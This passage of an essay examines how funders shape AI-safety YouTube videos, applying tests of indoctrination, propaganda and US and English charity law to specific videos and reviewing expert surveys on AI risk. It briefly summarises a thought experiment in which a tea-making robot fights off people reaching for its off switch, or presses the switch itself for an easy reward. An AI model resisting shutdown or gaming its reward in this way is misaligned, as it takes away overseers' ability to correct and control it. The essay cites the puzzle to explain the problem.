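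Interviews are limited evidence of a funder's influence, because journalists take pride in their independence and may not notice, or admit, that a grant affected their choice of story. Interviews also can't show what the same newsroom would have published without the money. Even so, Scott and colleagues' findings suggest that the weaker routes deserve most of the attention, since subject matter shifted without anyone giving orders. The effect could well be larger on YouTube, because a YouTuber may do the editing, the reporting and the grant applications alone, whereas a newsroom has editors and professional rules between the donor and the reporter.

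### Putting a number on the message

Funders who want to see impact need some way of measuring it. Abramovitch worked with Austin Chen of Manifund on the 2025 method for comparing channels, which in full is:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × message alignment

Dividing the result by the video's cost gives a score per dollar.

Audience quality is 1 for the average person worldwide, and higher for people with more influence or more potential to work on AI safety. In the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch explained that he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. Fidelity combines how well the intended message comes across with how important it is, and an average Miles video scores 1. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how well the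 message suits the funder. In Abramovitch's example, a funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety gives that message 1. "Pause AI" might get 0.5, and "accelerate AI as fast as possible" gets −1.

If a 10-minute video gets a million views and viewers watch 33 percent of it on average, they spend 3.3 million minutes on it. An audience factor of 4, which Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, raises that to 13.2 million. If the video cost $50,000 to make and fidelity and alignment are both 1, it scores 264 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. If the funder likes the message only half as much and sets alignment at 0.5, the score drops to 132, although the viewers, the cost and the quality of the explanation are the same. Abramovitch thought good channels managed 150 to 300, so this one judgment moves the video from the upper part of that range to below it. With alignment at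 −1, the score would be −264, and every additional viewer would lower it further.

Whether this penalises balance depends on what the funder wants. A funder who most wants to show that thoughtful people disagree about AI, and to present their best arguments, would give a balanced film full marks. A funder who mainly wants viewers to worry would take points off a film that spent half its time on good reasons not to worry. If that funder scored the worrying half at 1 and the reassuring half at −1, the average would be zero, however many people watched. A balanced film could make up for a milder penalty by reaching people who avoid one-sided videos. At an alignment of 0.5, it would need twice the audience to match the score of a film with an alignment of 1.

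Accuracy is not a separate factor. A funder who cares about it can allow for it in the scores, but fidelity as Abramovitch defines it concerns whether viewers receive the intended message, and that message can be false.

Alignment scores seem to have made little difference to the 2025 ranking. Abramovitch told Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and podcaster whose channels scored badly, that his alignment score was very similar to other people's and that audience quality accounted for most of the difference. Rational Animations came eighth with or without the quality scores, because its videos cost so much. But all the channels were included for their work on AI safety, so the ranking is little evidence of how a sceptical channel would have fared.

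Errors in the data were a bigger problem. Miles replied that Abramovitch had overestimated his funding and missed most of the viewing time on his videos, many of which are on Computerphile. He said that correcting both errors would multiply his estimated cost-effectiveness by between 12.5 and 14.8. Trazzi found that the viewing time for his TikTok clips was off by about a factor of ten.

Trazzi raised more fundamental objections in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). He argued that minutes watched are the wrong thing to count if funders want people to act. The YouTuber Siliconversations had published a video urging people to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI, and it produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. The Rational Animations video with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails, as Trazzi understood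 from people at both organisations. He also thought it made little sense to rank podcasts against short clips and animated explainers, because they have different purposes, and he wanted extra credit for original work such as Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*.

One of Trazzi's proposed formulas multiplies views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. Taken literally, it gives a score of zero to any video that asks for nothing, even an excellent explanation of how neural networks learn. A funder who used it would have more reason to prefer campaign videos than one who used Abramovitch's version. Trazzi recognized part of this problem, warning that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted because some videos are only the first step in a career change that takes years.

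There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy or any other large funder has used the measure, though there are signs of interest in measurement. Abramovitch said it shouldn't dictate where Open Philanthropy's money went without further analysis. One commenter expected it to be a useful reference for some applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which is related to the Long-Term Future Fund. Trazzi had talked to someone at Open Philanthropy while drawing up a separate list of criteria, which included how much of a creator's content was about safety.

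Creators still took the scores seriously. Abramovitch reported that many of them objected to the method and generally preferred versions that scored them higher. Trazzi scored his ten best-performing TikToks and wrote that this made him ask whether he was reaching the right people and how far he agreed with what he posted. Those are good questions, but he asked them because of rough scores from someone who helps decide where Manifund's money goes, and Manifund was already paying for his short clips. Abramovitch was slightly worried that creators would start making videos to raise their scores.

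### Did the creators already believe it?

Funded creators can reply that they held these views before anyone paid them. This holds up well for Miles, who wrote under Abramovitch's post that he had funded his early videos himself and began asking for money in about 2018. He estimated that people had watched his AI safety videos, including those on Computerphile, for roughly 144 million minutes, and that about 22 million of those minutes came from early work unrelated to funding. Most of the viewing came later, so the grants may have affected how many videos he could make, but they can't explain why he took up the subject.

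Rational Animations is a less clear case. The channel started nine months before its first Open Philanthropy grants, and concern about AI fits its original mission. But AI safety became a particular focus while Open Philanthropy was paying for videos. Either the founder's interests or the funder's could explain this change. In the ControlAI video, the narrator says that the subject has always been important to the channel. That is reasonable as a statement about AI risk, but it doesn't explain the channel's support for ControlAI's campaign.

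The reply mostly fails for the Frame fellows, because people who are new to the vocabulary of AI safety can't have held detailed views on the subject for long. IA Mania changed its tone after receiving free advice, which shows that persuasion can work without payment.

If creators sincerely hold the views in their videos, then money didn't buy their opinions. But a funder can also shape what the public hears by choosing whom to pay, and this works best when the creators are sincere. A foundation that pays only people who already agree with it will get honest videos, and the public will hear that side more often than it otherwise would. Perhaps the public had been hearing too little of it, given how much AI companies can spend on promoting their products. The creators' sincerity can't settle that question, because the creators the foundation passed over were presumably sincere too.

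The reply would be more convincing if these funders also paid capable people to disagree with them. ControlAI's deal with SciShow comes closest, since Green has doubts about extinction. But ControlAI funded the episode, and Green expressed those doubts in a statement to a newspaper.

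## Tests for telling education from advocacy

ControlAI says on its website that it helps journalists and creators produce "top-tier educational content" about superintelligence. The same page calls for preventing anyone from building it and gives visitors a button for contacting their representative. The two are compatible, because campaigners can teach people a great deal. But campaigners have an obvious reason to call their campaign videos educational, and so do their opponents to call educational videos propaganda.

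For decades, philosophers of education, judges and tax officials have looked for a test that doesn't depend on whose side one is on. The philosophers wanted to know when teaching turns into indoctrination, while the judges and tax officials had to decide which organisations qualify for a tax break for educating the public.

### Four criteria for indoctrination

Until the 1910s or so, American educators used "education" and "indoctrination" to mean the same thing. *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007) attributes the change to John Dewey and other progressive educators, who objected to implanting beliefs in children when schools could teach them to reason. By the 1960s, most philosophers assumed that indoctrination was bad and argued about why. *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination* (Huttunen, 2016) credits Ivan Snook, a New Zealand philosopher of education,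 with sorting their answers into four classes: the teacher's intention, the method, the content, and the outcome for the learner.

Snook himself chose intention as the test, defining indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something "regardless of the evidence". The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare had already defended a similar view, partly because it explains why parents who tell a three-year-old that stealing is wrong aren't indoctrinating. The parents expect the child to think the matter over later.

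A test based on intention can miss sincere believers. In *Intention Is Not Enough*, Burtt (2007) describes a teacher so sure of a religious view that she expects any possible evidence to support it. She doesn't intend to indoctrinate anyone, but she chooses which evidence the class sees, and her pupils end up closed to anything that contradicts her. Someone who has spent fifteen years worrying about AI, or building it, could easily make a video in the same spirit.

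A second group of philosophers defined indoctrination by its method, as getting people to believe things without letting them weigh the reasons, for instance by leaning on authority or ignoring awkward questions. This definition is too broad. Casement (1983) notes in *Another Look At Indoctrination* that schools teach multiplication tables and French grammar, without objection, in ways that would look sinister in a politics lesson.

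The test also misses cases it should catch. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) gives the example of students who are taught that God exists, along with arguments for the claim and rebuttals to the usual challenges. They can defend the belief in a debate, but most people would still call them indoctrinated. A video therefore doesn't pass merely because the narrator raises two objections and answers them. It also matters whether those are the objections that informed critics make.

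In *Ethics and Education* (1966), R. S. Peters, who helped establish philosophy of education as a discipline in Britain, asked what counts as education. One of his conditions, about method, was that learners must know what is going on and take part willingly. This excludes hypnosis and conditioning but little on YouTube, since a person can knowingly and willingly watch a very misleading film.

John Wilson put more weight on content. He argued that teachers indoctrinate when they present an uncertain belief as certain. A belief is uncertain if a sane and sensible person could see the relevant facts and arguments and still reject it. Hare replied that a content criterion assumes there is a right doctrine and that the teacher knows it. Thomas Green, an American philosopher, pointed out that people can indoctrinate others with the truth. For example, a child who believes that the Earth goes round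 the Sun only because the teacher shouts at doubters doesn't know why it is true.

Green was also interested in outcome, meaning how learners end up holding a belief. Casement went further and thought outcome alone could settle some cases. One of his imaginary teachers presents three views of stealing: that it is wrong, that it is sometimes right, and that the strong should take what they can. The teacher wants the pupils to decide for themselves, but a preference for the first view shows through, and some of them adopt it out of awe. Casement calls this indoctrination, which seems harsh, since the teacher did roughly what a fair-minded teacher should. Ranalli, who defends an outcome theory, acknowledges a different problem. A person who refuses to consider flat-earth arguments is dogmatic, but it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong.

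The four criteria also need very different evidence when applied to videos. Judging intention requires knowing what the creator was thinking, and judging outcome requires following viewers afterward to find out whether they can still change their minds. Anyone can examine method and content by watching the video, so in practice assessments rely mostly on those two.

Burtt proposed looking at habits instead of single beliefs. Teaching is a long relationship, and Burtt asks whether a teacher's conduct over that time tends to make students believe things without evidence. A subscriber who has watched 40 Rational Animations videos has something like that relationship with the channel, unlike someone who has seen only one clip.

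Sonia Maria Pavel, a political philosopher, thinks the search for criteria is a mistake. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pavel argues that any definition of indoctrination will also cover things no school can avoid, such as choosing the authors for a philosophy course. Most students can't evaluate that choice, because they would have to know the field about as well as the professor does. Pavel believes that people who argue about indoctrination are avoiding the harder question of what schools should teach.

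The argument is strongest for small children, because the school is still building the abilities they need to judge its lessons. Most people who watch a film about AI can already reason, and they can watch a rebuttal an hour later. But Pavel's point about the syllabus applies to them too, because viewers can check an argument's logic much more easily than they can notice that the writer left out the best reply.

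### Honest advocacy and propaganda

Advocacy is communication meant to win support for a position or an action. It can be truthful, well reasoned and open about its aim. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking, explains why, and answers questions is an advocate, and the patient probably learns something. Because education and advocacy overlap, showing that a video argues for something doesn't show that it fails to educate.

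Propaganda, a narrower category, is communication meant to win support by getting around people's judgement, for example by hiding or distorting relevant facts or by using fear in place of reasons. The propagandist may be sincere, and the message may be true. Green placed propagandizing next to lying, further from real teaching than indoctrination is. According to Burtt, indoctrinated people can reflect on a belief and still find what look like good reasons for it, but anyone who looks into how a propagandist produced a belief will find unfair methods.

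Thomas and Fontenrose's *Education, Propaganda, and the Methodology Test*, a training text for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), quotes a different definition of propaganda. A government lawyer wrote in 1920 that propaganda mainly serves the purposes of whoever spreads it, while education benefits the person who receives it. By that standard, a letter asking for donations after an earthquake is propaganda, because its purpose is to help the victims, not the recipients. In 1930, Judge Learned Hand dismissed the term as "a polemical word used to decry the publicity of the other side".

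Hand had a point. A critic who calls a film propaganda should be able to say which fact the writer hid or distorted, or where the writer appealed to fear instead of making an argument. The word "propaganda" adds little to those specific criticisms.

### The "full and fair" test in American tax law

In the United States, educational organisations can qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which frees them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The IRS therefore has to decide which applicants count as educational. Schools and universities are easy to classify, but the IRS has struggled for a century with groups that argue for a position.

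At first, officials judged a group by its purpose. A 1919 regulation excluded associations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda". In 1932 a federal appeals court considered two organisations that promoted the economist Henry George's idea of a single tax on land. It ruled that the one that taught George's ideas was educational but the one that advocated adopting the tax was not.

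In 1959, the Treasury switched to a test of how an organisation presents its case. Under the regulation, an organisation may argue for a position and still be educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinion. An organisation that mainly presents unsupported opinion does not qualify.

The IRS applied this wording to *Big Mama Rag*, a feminist monthly whose editors printed whatever would advance the women's movement and refused anything they thought would damage it. The agency decided that such a newspaper could not give a full and fair exposition, and denied its publisher a tax exemption. In Big Mama Rag v. United States (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington reversed that result and held that the regulation was so vague that it violated the First Amendment. The IRS's *Implications of the Decision in Big Mama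 Rag, Inc* quotes the judges at length.

They found two faults in the standard. Nobody could tell which groups had to meet it, since the IRS seemed to apply it to those it considered controversial. It was also unclear what the standard required, because whether readers see a statement as fact or opinion, or as an appeal to reason or emotion, depends partly on whether they already agree with the writer. An official could therefore reject groups for their views without admitting it.

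The judges illustrated this with two bumper stickers. One shows a skull and crossbones with the words "Smoking rots your lungs", and the other says "Smoking is hazardous to your health". The first is more emotional, but both give the same message with the same amount of factual detail, and the court considered them equally educational. A creator who puts a skull in the thumbnail of an AI video could make the same defence. It would be weaker, though, because nobody has observed the effects of a superintelligence on a civilisation, whereas researchers had established the effects of smoking on lungs by 1980.

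Three years later the same court heard a case about the National Alliance, a white supremacist group. Its newsletter reported violent crimes by Black people, named Jews in important positions, and concluded that white Americans should remove both groups from society, by force if necessary. Fairchild (1983), in *National Alliance v. United States of America*, wrote for the court that this material was not educational under any reasonable meaning of the word. Even if every incident had happened as described, the group gave no reasoning to connect a few incidents to its claims about whole peoples.

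Fairchild also suggested that someone who explains an easily demonstrated claim is clearly educating, but that as a view becomes harder to demonstrate, the speaker must offer more than assertion and repetition. By that reasoning, a narrator can simply state that computers have become faster, but must give considerably more support before telling viewers that a superintelligent computer would kill them.

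In the National Alliance case, government lawyers had proposed four criteria, which they called the methodology test. The court thought they reduced the vagueness but did not decide whether they cured it. The agency later published them in IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986), where they appear as four signs that an organisation's method is not educational:

1. A significant part of what the organisation communicates consists of viewpoints that it doesn't support with facts.
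2. It distorts the facts it offers as support.
3. It makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging terms, and draws its conclusions more from strong feelings than from objective evaluation.
4. It isn't trying to develop the audience's understanding, because it ignores their background or training in the subject.

The IRS can still approve an organisation that shows one of these signs, because it considers all the facts and allows for exceptional circumstances. The 1959 wording remains in the regulation, and the methodology test explains how the IRS applies it.

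In 1994 the Tax Court applied the test to the Nationalist Movement, another white supremacist group, and held three of the four factors against it. The court couldn't decide whether the group's newsletter failed on distortion, because the government had not pointed to specific distorted facts. The judges themselves found one obvious example, an article reporting that the Anti-Defamation League had called for nationalists to be killed. The article later explained that the writer had inferred this from the phrases "must be stopped" and "pay the price", and the court considered such an obvious distortion less serious than one readers can't see. On the fourth factor, the court noted that the members' average age was in the low twenties, while the newsletter was full of references to people and events of the 1960s.

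The same judges held that the four factors are not too vague, and that they don't require an organisation to present and rebut opposing views. But Reed (2017), a professor of legal studies, argues that the test is still vague, and that presenting opposing views works as an unwritten fifth factor. If Reed is right, a channel that never mentions its critics could fail the test for a reason that isn't in the published rules.

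### What a private foundation may not pay for

Even educational organisations face limits on lobbying. Public charities may do some, but private foundations, which typically get their money from one person or family that also controls them, can in practice do almost none. Section 4945 of the tax code puts an excise tax on a foundation's "taxable expenditures", mainly attempts to influence legislation or a particular election. The tax can also apply to grants to individuals if the IRS hasn't approved the foundation's procedures, and to grants to organisations that aren't public charities if the foundation doesn't monitor how they use the money. Managers who knowingly approve such spending can owe tax as well.

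A message can discuss a political subject without being lobbying. The law firm Alston & Bird (2016) lists three conditions for lobbying: there must be specific legislation, and the message must refer to it and express a view on it. Outside referendums, a message to the general public must usually also encourage people to act on that legislation. Foundations may also pay for discussion of broad social and economic problems, including ones that governments will eventually have to deal with, as long as nobody argues for or against a specific proposal or directly urges the audience to act on one.

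The exception for nonpartisan analysis is broader. Despite the name, such an analysis can take a side, even on a bill that legislators are about to vote on. It must present the facts fully and fairly enough for people to reach their own conclusions, and the foundation must make the results available to the public. The analysis also must not directly encourage people to act, for instance by telling them to write to their senator. Thomas and Fontenrose add that the Treasury's examples exclude work that presents only one side. That seems stricter than the methodology test, although the regulation describes the two standards in nearly the same words.

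The U.S. Tax Court's *Parks v. Commissioner* (2015) concerned $639,073 that the Parks Foundation spent between 1997 and 2000 on 30- and 60-second radio messages supporting or opposing measures on which Oregonians were about to vote. The foundation won on one set of expenses, but the court taxed most of the rest and made the foundation's manager pay too. *Ninth Circuit Affirms Parks Case* reports that the appeals judges agreed, finding that the messages "distorted the facts presented to the public or omitted supporting facts entirely". Half a minute leaves little room for a full and fair exposition, though length wasn't the legal problem.

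### Purpose in English charity law

English judges pay more attention to an organisation's purpose. Advancing education is a charitable purpose, but changing the law or government policy, at home or abroad, is a political one. An organisation that exists to do that can't be a charity, even if it argues carefully.

The leading case, McGovern v Attorney-General, concerned a trust set up by Amnesty International. In 1981 Mr Justice Slade ruled that several of its aims, including the release of prisoners of conscience, were political because they involved pressing governments to change their laws and decisions. Slade reasoned that a court has no good way to tell whether a change in the law would benefit the public. The trust's research into human rights would have been charitable by itself, but its political aims disqualified it because every purpose of a charity must be charitable.

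In Southwood v Attorney General (2000), a group said it wanted to educate the public about militarism and disarmament. The Court of Appeal read the group's background papers and concluded that it wanted to persuade people that demilitarisation is the way to get peace. The judges had no objection to lessons that start from the premise that peace is generally preferable to war, but they objected to the group's aim because they couldn't say whether it would benefit the public.

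In the AI debate, "Human extinction would be bad" resembles the premise about peace, while "Governments should prohibit superintelligence" resembles demilitarisation, because people who agree that extinction would be bad disagree about whether a ban would prevent it.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, says in its guidance that they may campaign for a change in the law to support their charitable purposes, as long as political activity doesn't become the reason they exist. For example, a hospice can lobby for better pain relief, but an organisation whose only aim was a law on pain relief would have a political purpose.

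American law reaches a similar result with a different test. If an organisation's main goal requires legislation, and it campaigns for that goal instead of publishing nonpartisan analysis, the IRS treats it as an "action organization" and denies it 501(c)(3) status, even if its methods are good.

### The tests on two videos

Robert Miles's Computerphile video about the "stop button" problem is a good example of a technical tutorial. Suppose engineers build a robot whose only goal is to make tea, and fit it with a button that turns it off. If the robot is about to tread on a baby and someone reaches for the button, it has a reason to fight them off, because it can't make tea once it is off. If the engineers then give it the same reward for the button being pressed as for making tea, it has a reason to press the button itself at once, because that is less work. Miles made the video in 2017,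 before any grant on record, but none of these tests depends on who paid for a video.

The other example is the last minute of the video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI, which supplied money and a co-author. Earlier in the video, the narrator admits that nobody is sure when superintelligence might arrive and that the future could go other ways. But at the end, the narrator thanks ControlAI for its support, tells viewers that "we're running out of time", and asks them to visit ControlAI's website and "join the movement to protect humanity's future".

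The table illustrates the tests and is not a legal finding. Most of the legal rules wouldn't apply to the people and organisations involved. ControlAI's American organisation, as a 501(c)(4), doesn't have to be educational. Miles received grants as an individual, and it is unconfirmed whether Rational Animations has charitable status in any country. The last three rows therefore show how the rules would apply if an American educational charity, an American private foundation or an English charity had been responsible for each video.

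| Test | Miles on the stop button | Last minute of the ControlAI video |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Probably passes. Miles tries out solutions and shows why they fail | Unclear. The makers want viewers to act, but may also want them to weigh the evidence |
| Method | Passes. Viewers can check each step | Fails alone, because urgency takes the place of reasons. Arguable if the rest of the video counts |
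| Content | Mostly passes. The puzzle follows from its assumptions, but people dispute how well those fit real AI | Fails. The narrator treats it as certain that time is short and that joining will help |
| Outcome | Unknown | Unknown |
| Advocacy or propaganda | Neither, though it may leave viewers worried | Open advocacy. The narrator says who supported the video and what viewers should do |
| Revenue Procedure 86-43 | Passes on all four factors | Weak on the first factor and perhaps the third. The whole video would probably pass |
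| Section 4945 | Not lobbying | Probably not lobbying, because the narrator mentions no specific legislation |
| English charity law | Educational | Political if a ban is the charity's purpose. Possibly acceptable if it supports another, charitable purpose |

The tests agree fairly well about Miles's video. It is weakest on content, because a real AI system may not pursue one goal as single-mindedly as the robot does. The argument depends on the assumption that it would, but Miles makes that assumption easy to notice. The video could still do badly on outcome if fans adopted Miles's worries because they liked him. Casement would presumably call that indoctrination, but most people would say that Miles had explained a puzzle well and some viewers had been lazy.

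The tests give much more conflicting results for the closing appeal. It does worst on method and content, but section 4945 would probably not stop a private foundation from paying for it, because the tax rule is about legislation and a narrator can be urgent without mentioning any. A foundation's lawyer might still be nervous about the link, because ControlAI says that it helps tens of thousands of people contact their representatives, and that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign partly because they received thousands of these messages.

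Conversely, a filmmaker could spend 40 minutes on the best arguments for and against a bill to license large AI models, interview people on both sides, conclude that the bill is a good idea, and ask viewers to write to their senators. A philosophy teacher would approve of nearly all of it, but that final request could make the whole film a taxable expenditure for a private foundation that funded it. The legal test is therefore a poor guide to whether a video treats its viewers fairly or misleads them.

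The result also depends on how much of the video one judges. Revenue Procedure 86-43 applies to an organisation's communications in general, and by that measure one emotional minute after a long argument is a small fault, because viewers who have followed the argument know why the narrator is worried. But the case for ControlAI rests on assertion even when the whole video is judged, because the script gives reasons to think superintelligence is dangerous and almost none to think that ControlAI, out of all the groups working on the problem, has the right plan.

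### The dispute over the closing appeal

People who already worried about AI made much the same complaint. When Rational Animations posted the script on LessWrong, a forum where many such people gather, a commenter who helps run the site called it a great video but wished it had been less tied to one organisation. The commenter would have preferred a general overview of what people can do about AI risk, because it would age better and be less likely to betray viewers' trust.

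The channel partly agreed, replying that a general section on what to do would have aged better because it would not have depended on one group's reputation or on how good a particular action looked at the time. It then asked whether the commenter objected to ControlAI in particular or would have objected to any organisation.

The commenter objected both to ControlAI in particular and, more generally, to videos recommending organisations. The commenter feared that viewers would go on to see other ControlAI material that would stir them up about deepfakes because a ban might slow AI down, rather than because its makers thought deepfakes worth banning. Viewers who later realised this would feel used, and cooperation on AI risk would become harder. The exchange on LessWrong doesn't establish that this accusation about motives is true, but the general objection doesn't depend on it. The commenter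 thought that few organisations were trustworthy enough for a video to recommend, and said that LessWrong itself keeps advertisements for particular organisations off its front page. The commenter regretted that it had made an exception for its own fundraising appeal.

Another participant asked for a list of organisations that would qualify, and added that it is easier to stay trustworthy if you rarely speak to the public. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants campaigners to be both influential and beyond reproach. It is a weaker defence of Rational Animations, which could have ended the video by naming several organisations or none.

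The objection also covers what viewers receive after the video, which the four criteria and the legal tests mostly miss. Those tests apply to the video's content, which a careful viewer can check while watching. When a narrator tells people to join an organisation, the channel is also vouching for whatever that organisation later sends them, which nobody at the channel has read.

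## When a claim is contested, and what balance it calls for

The closing appeal for ControlAI did badly on John Wilson's test because the narrator treated uncertain claims as certain. Applying that test to a whole film requires knowing which claims are uncertain. A narrator would mislead viewers by saying that AI is sure to kill everyone, but also by saying that scientists still disagree about whether smoking causes cancer.

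Teachers have the same problem. Few parents mind if a teacher tells students that the Earth goes round the Sun, but most would object if the teacher told them how to vote. Philosophers of education have discussed three criteria for deciding which questions to leave open.

### Three criteria for an open question

The behavioural criterion treats a question as open if people disagree about it, which is easy to check. But Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, objected in 1981 that enough ignorant or stubborn people could then make anything controversial, including the shape of the Earth. Anyone with enough money could do the same. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades funding efforts to create doubt about the harms of smoking.

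By the political criterion, a question is open if the values a democracy expects its citizens to share, such as equal rights, don't settle it. A teacher can then say that slavery was wrong, but not how high taxes should be. Keeping AI under human control may be close to a shared value in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults there want the government to prioritise it. People agree less about how fast AI should develop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, with Democrats more worried than Republicans. A film could therefore assume that people should stay in control of AI, but not that banning superintelligence is the way to ensure it.

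The main objection is that values can't answer factual questions. The number of Americans who want AI under control isn't evidence about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Michael Hand, who compared the criteria in 2008, also thought that teachers sometimes have good answers to questions that shared values leave open, and that they shouldn't have to hide those answers.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied American high school classes for *The Political Classroom* (2015), prefer to ask whether a question is currently contested in politics, for instance on ballots, in courts or in legislatures. They apply this test to questions about what to do, and decide factual questions by evidence. The test's weakness is that political attention can change faster than the arguments. Hardly any legislator was discussing superintelligence in 2019, when Robert Miles received his first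 recorded grant. By September 2026, Axios reported, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence.

Under Dearden's own epistemic criterion, a question is open if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable, given the available evidence and arguments. Hand defends this criterion because he thinks education should help people form rational beliefs, and a teacher who presents a settled question as open makes that harder. The usual objection is that whoever decides what is reasonable has opinions too. Hand, for example, argued that schools should teach it as settled that homosexuality is morally acceptable, because the arguments against it fail. Many religious parents disagree with him and consider their view reasonable.

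After the student protests of the late 1960s, left and right in West Germany accused each other of using civics lessons to recruit. In 1976 the civic education agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg invited educators from both camps to a conference in Beutelsbach, near Stuttgart, to look for a rule that teachers of different politics could accept. One participant, Hans-Georg Wehling, wrote down three principles on which they seemed to agree, though they never voted on a text. Teachers may not overwhelm pupils with an opinion and so keep them from forming their own. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must be taught as controversial. Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it.

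The Beutelsbach rule on controversy is practical because a teacher can find out what scholars and politicians disagree about without first deciding who is right. It still shares some of the behavioural criterion's weakness, since scholars can keep arguing after the evidence has settled a question, or agree because nobody has looked closely. For an AI explainer, it seems sensible to treat policy questions as open when shared values don't settle them, and factual questions as open when the evidence doesn't. Expert disagreement is then a good clue that a factual question is open, though not proof.

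### What researchers have told surveyors

One of the best-known numbers in the debate comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received that version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

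AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk, and critics suspected that this affected the result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger.

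AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds well to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 15 percent of recipients took part. Those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so it is unlikely that a keen minority produced the number. This doesn't make the number more informative, though. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may partly be a polite response to being asked to put a figure on something they can't rule out.

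The wording of a survey question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A more basic weakness it lists is that AI experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), because it hasn't happened before.

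In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London team (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at about 11 percent, and only 3 percent named existential risk. When asked about AI as a whole, 87 percent of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

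The 3 percent is easy to misread, because someone might think AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and still worry most about their job. The categories also divide up closely related fears. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists alignment and control at 4.0 percent, advanced AI at 2.0, unspecified safety fears at 1.6 and disempowerment at 1.0. Even combined with existential risk (3.4 percent before rounding), these are still a small minority of at most 12 percent, since one answer could count under several headings.

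The London team invited 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, while AI Impacts puts the London survey's rate at 4 percent. Both figures are right, since about 7.6 percent of the people invited began the survey, 5.3 percent finished it, and 4.3 percent were in the final sample of 4,260. In both surveys, the great majority of AI researchers did not respond. The London answers date from June and July 2024, although the paper appeared in 2026, so they are less than a year newer than those from AI Impacts.

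Two panels are more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), together with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Computer scientists are a minority on the panel, and made up 63 of the 277 experts who answered one round in 2025. The rest were economists, people in industry and researchers at think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

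In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To count, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 80 percent. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Including the 20 percent chance that it won't happen before 2100 moves the date with even odds to roughly the late 2050s.

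The other panel, on harm, comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the following five years. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities, which covers both misuse and systems with the wrong goals, had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent.

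These numbers sound more alarming than the AI Impacts median, but "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. A video that said the study found a 20 percent chance of the world ending by 2030 would be badly wrong.

Some evidence of expert opinion comes from people who volunteered it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A petition shows that its signatories are concerned, but not how many of their colleagues read it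 and chose not to sign. People may also want a slowdown mainly because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks.

A public event at Harvard on AI existential risk shows how much an estimate can depend on who is asked. Before it began, audience members answered a question adapted from AI Impacts and gave a mean of 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' figure. Slightly different wording and intervening progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also more likely than most to expect it.

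### Most experts, according to The Washington Post

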